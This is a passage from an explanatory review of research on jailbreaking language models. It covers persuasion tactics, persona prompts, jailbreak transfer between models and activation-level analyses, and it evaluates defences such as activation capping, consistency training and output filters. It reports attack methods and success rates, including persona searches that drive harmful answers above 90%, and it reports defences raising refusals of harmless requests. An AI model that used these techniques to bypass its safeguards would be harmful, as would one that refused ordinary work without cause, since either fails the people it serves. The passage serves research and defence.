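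Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The models sometimes identified the tactic. In the praise condition, one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up".

The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, because persuasion can make the most difference there, so these percentages aren't typical success rates for dangerous requests. An earlier version of the study found a much larger effect on GPT-4o mini, from 33.4% to 72.1%, but that model was older and didn't reason before answering, and one of the requests in that version was only for an insult.

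Several prompts also give the model a small role. The role is the same in the control prompts, so it can't explain the increase by itself, but the experiment isn't completely free of personas.

Meincke and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that models learn from human text how people respond to experts, favours and family. Training on people's ratings then rewards the model for cooperating. This is a kind of imitation, but it doesn't require a compliant writer to replace the Assistant. In the mixture formula, persuasion could make the Assistant itself more likely to answer without giving any other writer more weight. If that's right, persuasion is evidence against the claim that every jailbreak changes the persona, but not against the broader idea that models imitate people.

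Commitment had the largest effect, and it best fits the idea that a jailbreak changes which writer the model imitates. When the harmful request arrives, the conversation already contains a helpful answer to a similar request, which is evidence that this Assistant answers such requests. But the control prompt in the published example has no earlier exchange, so some of the 36-point gain might come from having any earlier conversation about chemistry, even one without a commitment.

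### Comparing the effects inside the model

Attacks that look different might still change the same thing inside the model. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky compared 25 types of jailbreak in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024; conference version 2026), using 352 harmful requests and four models. They averaged the difference that each type made to a model's activations, which gave one direction per type.

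The cosine similarity between these directions was positive for every pair of jailbreak types and mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero, so the overlap isn't due to chance. But at a similarity of 0.5, only a quarter of each direction's squared length lies along the other (0.5² = 0.25), so much of each direction is specific to its type. Some of the overlap may also have a mundane cause, such as the extra text that most jailbreaks add.

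The researchers then subtracted the direction for one jailbreak type from the model's activations while it processed successful jailbreaks, including other types. The average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%. Subtracting a random direction lowered it to between 57% and 71%, so some of the fall, but probably less than half, came from disturbing the activations in any direction.

Persona attacks formed their own cluster in Vicuna and, less clearly, in the other models. They therefore share part of their effect with other jailbreaks and, in at least one model, also have something in common that those other jailbreaks lack. This is roughly what one would expect if imitation were one of several ways to weaken refusal.

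But the subtraction test has the same weakness as Chowdhury and colleagues' repair experiment. If every jailbreak direction points partly away from refusal, subtracting any of them may just push the model towards refusing. The study also left out Base64 and prompts with many examples, although it included an attack with a few examples.

Kirch and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion, because their probes often failed to predict success on jailbreak methods they hadn't been trained on. The exception was the Mistral model that had no explicit safety training, where the probes transferred consistently better. Perhaps safety training leaves different weaknesses for different attacks, whereas a model without it has only one weak defense, but this is a guess based on one model out of five.

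The two studies may not conflict. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky measured what each type of jailbreak changes on average, while Kirch and colleagues looked for what distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones. Most jailbreaks may weaken refusal somewhat, and whether an attempt succeeds may still depend on features specific to its type.

### Why jailbreaks carry over between models

A jailbreak made for one model often works on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied this in 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They then sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model and scored the answers with the StrongREJECT judge.

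The similarity of two models was measured by giving both the same 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, the 100 others that one model represented most similarly were compared with the 100 for the other model. A score of 0.42 means that 42% of the pairings found in either model appeared in both. When two models were very similar by this measure, jailbreaks that were strong on one tended reliably to work on the other. When the models were less similar, how well jailbreaks transferred varied a lot.

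The researchers then made models more similar on purpose. They trained one model on another's answers to harmless instructions, along with some of the first model's own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests. In one pair, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model then worked better on the other model. Zou and colleagues had suspected something similar in 2023, when their strings worked especially well on GPT models. They had developed the strings on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

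Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not merely gaps in safety training. Their experiment shows that models can come to share vulnerabilities without copying each other's harmful answers, but the persona selection model would predict this too. A model that learns to answer harmless questions like another company's Assistant may pick up more of that Assistant's character, including when it complies with harmful requests. The main analysis compares models rather than types of attack, so it can't show whether the shared weakness involves personas.

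A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that persona-style jailbreaks transferred between models far more often than cipher-based ones. The paper's explanation is that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model. That would make persona prompts and ciphers different kinds of attack. However, ciphers might also transfer badly just because some models can't decode them, and so can't give harmful help with the request.

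### Is imitation necessary, sufficient or one route among several?

The weakest claim is that every jailbreak requires imitation. Nonsense strings and ciphers both work without suggesting a compliant writer, and the best available reply about nonsense strings relies on bugs to explain how the strings start to work.

If a model that complies is by definition imitating someone who complies, no result could count against the claim, and the claim would not help explain what causes jailbreaks. The mixture formula allows this definition, so one could still use it to defend the claim.

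The claim is testable only if it predicts a change of persona that researchers can measure without looking at whether the model complied. They could record a model's position on the Assistant Axis just before it answers prompts that use nonsense strings, ciphers, persuasion or personas, then reverse only the change in persona. If that stopped the persona prompts but not the ciphers and nonsense strings, imitation would not be necessary for a jailbreak. If it stopped all of them and the model still answered harmless questions normally, the claim would have much stronger support than it has now.

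Jailbreaks that use no persona don't affect the claim that imitation is enough for some jailbreaks. The best evidence for that claim is still the careless persona in *Persona Non Grata*, which made Llama much less safe even though the prompt didn't order it to answer.

The evidence best fits the idea that different jailbreaks weaken refusal by different routes, though jailbreak directions are only modestly similar, which is not enough to show that every attack weakens refusal in the same way. If the different routes all lead to weaker refusal, combining attacks should increase their effect. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a persona to a persuasion attack raised its success by 10–30% across several models, but a similar gain could occur if both attacks used the same route.

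## Defences, and what they reveal about the cause

Developers can try to stop a persona prompt from working by changing the text the model reads, its activations or its training, or by checking its answers. A defence can work without revealing why the jailbreak worked. Suppose the film club's manager reads every reply before it goes out and crosses out the killer's name. The spoilers stop, but the manager still doesn't know whether the model was imitating the usher or obeying the demand for every twist. If the spoilers stopped when the manager made the model less like the usher and changed nothing else, then imitating the usher was probably part of the cause.

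A defence therefore has to be narrow to count as evidence about why persona prompts work. It should stop persona prompts, have little effect on other jailbreaks, and not make the model refuse harmless requests. If it reduces compliance with all three, it has probably just made the model more likely to refuse in general, which would stop a jailbreak whatever its cause.

### Warnings and rewording

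Zhang and colleagues tried three defences against the persona prompts from their search. The first was a warning in the system message, which told the model that it is a helpful assistant, knows right from wrong and won't easily adopt a bad persona. The second had GPT-4o paraphrase the persona description. The third was an existing template that tells a model to put safety first. The table gives the percentage of requests refused.

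| Condition | GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | GPT-4o, AdvBench | GPT-4o, TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 98.7 | 84.8 | 99.2 | 90.9 |
| Persona, no defence | 1.3 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Persona and warning | 5.0 | 6.9 | 48.5 | 18.8 |
| Paraphrased persona | 30.2 | 22.4 | 26.7 | 23.3 |
| Persona and safety-first template | 18.5 | 26.6 | 16.2 | 11.2 |

None of the defences restored even half of the original refusals. The warning helped GPT-4o a good deal on AdvBench but hardly helped GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o may follow system messages more reliably, but the models were also tested with different persona prompts, which could explain the difference.

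The warning doesn't help much in choosing between the two accounts because it is both an instruction not to adopt the persona and a description of the Assistant, which is evidence about who is writing. The "Safety Monitor" persona in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* has the same ambiguity.

Paraphrasing is more informative, because it should change the wording but keep the character. Refusals rose to between 22% and 30%, a bigger change than we'd expect if only the character mattered. Some of the effect must have depended on the exact wording, which the search had picked from hundreds of versions, unless GPT-4o's paraphrases also toned the character down. But the models still didn't refuse most requests, so the exact wording doesn't explain the whole effect.

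These tests measured only refusals, and the personas had barely increased harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues also ran a search that rewarded harmful answers instead. The resulting persona got harmful answers from GPT-4o-mini on 45.1% of TrustLLM requests, compared with 28.8% for the original persona, even though the model refused more often. The researchers didn't test the defences against this new persona.

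An operator can also stop users from writing the system prompt. GPT-4o-mini refused 47.5% of AdvBench requests when the system prompt contained the most effective of the 35 characters that Zhang and colleagues started from. The lowest refusal rate was 62.7% when the character was at the start of the user's message instead, and 84.8% when it was at the end. Position made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which refused over 93% of the time in every case.

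Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much these defences hinder writers. A warning against bad personas applies to fiction too, so a novelist who asks for a murderer's monologue might get a softened character. Paraphrasing would reword the novelist's character notes before the model saw them.

### Keeping the model near the Assistant

Ordinary steering pushes every answer towards the Assistant, including answers that were already close to it. Lu and colleagues also tried activation capping, which changes the activations only when they move too far away. Let *v* be the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and let τ be the lowest position allowed along it. Capping replaces the activations *h* with

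*h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

Despite its name, the cap sets a lower limit on the position along the axis. Suppose a model had only two activations, *h* = (1, 0.5), with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3. Its position would be 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, which is 2 below the limit, so the minimum in the formula would be −2. The edit would add 2*v* to give (2.2, 2.1), whose position is exactly 3. If *h* were (4, 3) instead, its position would be 4.8, the minimum would be 0, and the edit would leave *h* unchanged.

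The researchers measured where 912,000 sample answers, some by the Assistant and some in other roles, fell along the axis. They got the best balance of safety and ability by setting τ at the 25th percentile, which is about where the average Assistant answer lies. This limit is quite strict and probably alters many ordinary answers a little. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, using layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

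With these settings, harmful answers to 1,100 combinations of persona and question fell by nearly 60%. Lu and colleagues found no overall loss of ability on 541 instruction-following problems, 1,400 general-knowledge questions, 1,000 mathematics problems and 171 questions about emotional intelligence. They chose these settings from many, using these same tests, so the results are probably a little better than they would be on new tests.

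After a 60% fall, roughly a quarter to a third of the answers would still be harmful, because most were harmful before any edit. Either the cap didn't fully remove the character's influence, or some of the harmful answers had another cause.

Still, this is some of the better evidence for imitation. The prompt kept all its instructions, and the edit acted on a direction the researchers had built from characters rather than refusals. When they capped Qwen in the conversation about insider trading, it still played the information broker, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused. But the result has the same weakness as the one from ordinary steering, because many of the questions had harmless answers.

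None of the four ability tests measured creative writing, even though requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models furthest from the Assistant. The cap would therefore intervene when a novelist needs the model to write in another voice. Lu and colleagues also tested only open models without written-out reasoning, although persona prompts weaken refusals in some reasoning models too. They regard using the method in real products as an unsolved problem.

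Zhong and Li tested a repair aimed more directly at refusal. They had steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona, which cut its refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought the rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. The repair is specific, but it undoes a change they had made themselves. Against a real role-play prompt, Bosco and Srinivasan had to amplify refusal as well as suppress the persona. Amplifying refusal more strongly without suppressing the persona made the output break down.

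### A narrow repair with wide effects

A defence against a different jailbreak shows how easy it is to misread a successful fix. Some models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but answer it when the user asks how people did the same thing in the past. *ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) looked for the attention heads responsible by comparing requests where the change of tense worked with requests where it didn't, and picking out the heads that were important only in the first group.

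Switching off those heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut the attack's success rate from 42% to 29%, while switching off random heads lowered it by only one or two percentage points. Refusals on a set of difficult but harmless requests rose modestly, from 28.9% to 34.7%. This is fairly good evidence that the heads are part of the cause.

For the complete defence, the researchers learned how much to turn each part of the heads' output up or down, trained the model on refusals with those adjustments in place, and then removed the adjustments. The attack's success rate fell to 8%, but the model refused 66.8% of the difficult harmless requests. Success rates also fell for attacks that the training hadn't included, from 15% to 1% for strings of nonsense and from 30% to 15% for an attack called LogiBreak.

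Neither of those attacks depends on the past tense, so most of the improvement seems to come from a general increase in refusal. Only the first step is good evidence about the cause. ASGUARD doesn't deal with role play, but for any persona defence that includes refusal training, the effect of the narrow edit alone is likewise more informative about the cause than the final success rate.

### Training models to refuse in character

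In terms of the mixture formula, developers can lower the probability that the usher reveals the killer's identity without changing the probability that the writer is the usher. Ideally, he would still gossip about everything else.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had a model answer a plain request, then trained it to give the same answer when the request was wrapped in other text. Because the model generates its own training answers, they don't become outdated when a company changes its rules or builds a better model. A second version of the method trained the model to have the same activations for both prompts, but only over the text they share at the end.

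Both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to jailbreaks, and training on answers worked better. The activation version has less to train on when a wrapper adds text after the request, as Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers do with their closing instructions. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also takes the view that a model should still refuse a jailbreak prompt because the harmful intent is the same.

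Training a model to answer wrapped requests as if they were plain teaches it to disregard the whole wrapper, including the persona, the scenario and the orders. Its success therefore doesn't show which of these had made the model comply. Applying this training to every request could also leave the model unable to role-play.

In *Disentangling Intent from Role*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) focused more specifically on personas. They started with the same 35 characters as Zhang and colleagues, but their search kept the personas that produced the most harmful answers. The most effective one raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers to StrongREJECT requests from 1.6% to 93.6%. Searching for personas that produce harmful answers can therefore find much more effective ones, at least against a small open model.

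They then trained the models on 100 of the personas they had found. One part of the training penalised the quantity

*D*(π(· | *q*) ‖ π(· | *p*, *q*))

Here π(· | *q*) is the model's distribution over answers to a harmful request *q*, and π(· | *p*, *q*) is its distribution when the request comes with a persona *p*. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The researchers held the first distribution fixed, so training moved the answers given with the persona towards those given without it.

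The rest of the training taught the models to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones and to keep their general skills. A third of the general examples had answers written in a random persona, so that the models wouldn't learn to treat any persona as a sign of harm. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over several benchmarks. The personas in these tests were new to the models.

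| Model and test | Before training | Trained without the consistency penalty | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, new personas | 60.1 | 9.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no added persona | 24.4 | 13.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new personas | 30.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added persona | 10.2 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

The training works, but about nine-tenths of the improvement against new personas came without the consistency penalty, from ordinary safety training that included many examples with personas. That fits the idea that persona prompts succeed because refusal training covers them poorly. It also fits the imitation account, since the training may have taught the models that even reckless characters refuse harmful requests.

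With the fix, harmful answers also fell by more than half when the researchers added no persona. Some of those tests contain role-play jailbreaks of their own, but Llama's rate also fell from 12.5% to 7.5% on HarmBench's plain requests. The models also refused more harmless requests, with the refusal rate rising from 5.4% to 9.1% for Qwen and from 12.8% to 17.9% for Llama.

Scores on a role-play benchmark hardly changed. The average score for staying consistent with a character went from 2.83 to 2.82 in Qwen and from 2.69 to 2.63 in Llama. A model can apparently learn to refuse these requests without becoming much worse at ordinary role play.

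Making a model safe without weakening its role play may be harder when the character is a villain. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) argues that safety training limits how faithfully models can play characters who need to be deceitful, selfish or cruel. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in role-playing products, using the Joker as an example, and reports a training method that improved safety while keeping the role play useful. If safety training does make villains less convincing, a model's refusals and its portrayal of bad people probably aren't fully separate yet.

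Qin and colleagues found in their role-play study that models acknowledged a risk and then helped anyway. They base their defence on moral disengagement, psychologists' term for the ways people excuse themselves from their own standards. If moral disengagement is the cause, teaching a model to recognise more kinds of harm won't be enough, because it already recognises the harm.

### Giving the Assistant a stronger character

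Developers could also make the Assistant itself harder to displace. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a large model invent a kind, honest and upright person. The model then played that person while answering about 600 questions on personality and values and refusing 240 harmful requests. The researchers also turned the personality questions into everyday situations, then trained smaller models on all the answers without the description of the character.

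For comparison, they trained other copies on a similar amount of ordinary conversation, plus refusals of the same 240 requests, with the refusals written without the character. They then put harmful requests inside jailbreak templates from the collection by Shen and colleagues. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 30.1% of the time after the comparison training and 13.7% after training on the character. When the researchers started the model's answer with an agreeable opening instead, the rates were 42.6% and 16.5%.

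The persona selection model predicts roughly this. Answers about friendship and honesty are evidence about the Assistant's character, and an Assistant with that character should keep refusing even after a compliant first sentence. But the refusals written in character also appealed to ethics and empathy, and *Refuse without Refusal* found that giving reasons can improve refusal training without any character. A fairer comparison would give both sets of refusals the same reasons and vary only the personality.

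The benefit also mostly disappeared in models that had already been post-trained. On the jailbreak templates, ordinary refusal training did better than training on the character in both models tested, with rates of 51.3% against 55.3% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 1.3% against 7.2% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training on the character even made supplied openings more effective than they had been before any extra training. Perhaps a training set of this size can establish a character in a base model but can't do much to change an existing Assistant.

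### Filters that don't play the part

A filter is a separate program that reads the request, the answer or both, and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. It can ignore the persona's voice because it only has to label the text, not continue it. A filter that reads only the answer doesn't receive the persona prompt, and harmful information is harmful whichever persona gives it. Requests are harder to classify, since a professional persona or a plausible scenario can make a harmful request look legitimate.

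Li and colleagues compared their persona training with a simple filter, in which a language model checks the finished answer. The filter reduced harmful answers to persona prompts from 60.1% to 21.7% for Qwen and from 30.2% to 8.0% for Llama. On the benchmark of community jailbreak prompts, the two defences did about equally well, with rates of 15.9% for Qwen and 13.5% for Llama using the filter, and 17.6% and 13.3% using persona training. The filter's success is not evidence about why persona prompts work, because it would block the same answer if a cipher or a nonsense string had produced it.

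Li and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests for the training methods but not for the filter, so the comparison leaves out the filter's false alarms. False alarms matter a lot when harmful requests are rare. As an invented example, suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful messages but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. In a million messages, it would stop 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones.

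Those mistakes would probably affect writers more than other users. A filter has to distinguish a violent scene from usable instructions inside a story, and the automatic judges that Nguyen and colleagues compared disagreed widely about a jailbreak set inside a story. Checking answers for concrete help, instead of for violent or unpleasant content, should wrongly flag less fiction, but it requires a filter with more knowledge.

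*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the reviewer inside the model, as a second persona that judges the first one's answers. The researchers attacked it with a DAN prompt and a newer jailbreak. In 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, the reviewer never passed a harmful answer. An automated tester that targeted the reviewer succeeded after an average of four attempts.

The reviewer and the main persona share one network, so a jailbreak can change what a model writes in one role while leaving it able to recognise the harm in another. We would expect this if the jailbreak worked through the persona. The instruction-conflict account predicts the same result, because orders addressed to the main model don't apply to the reviewer.
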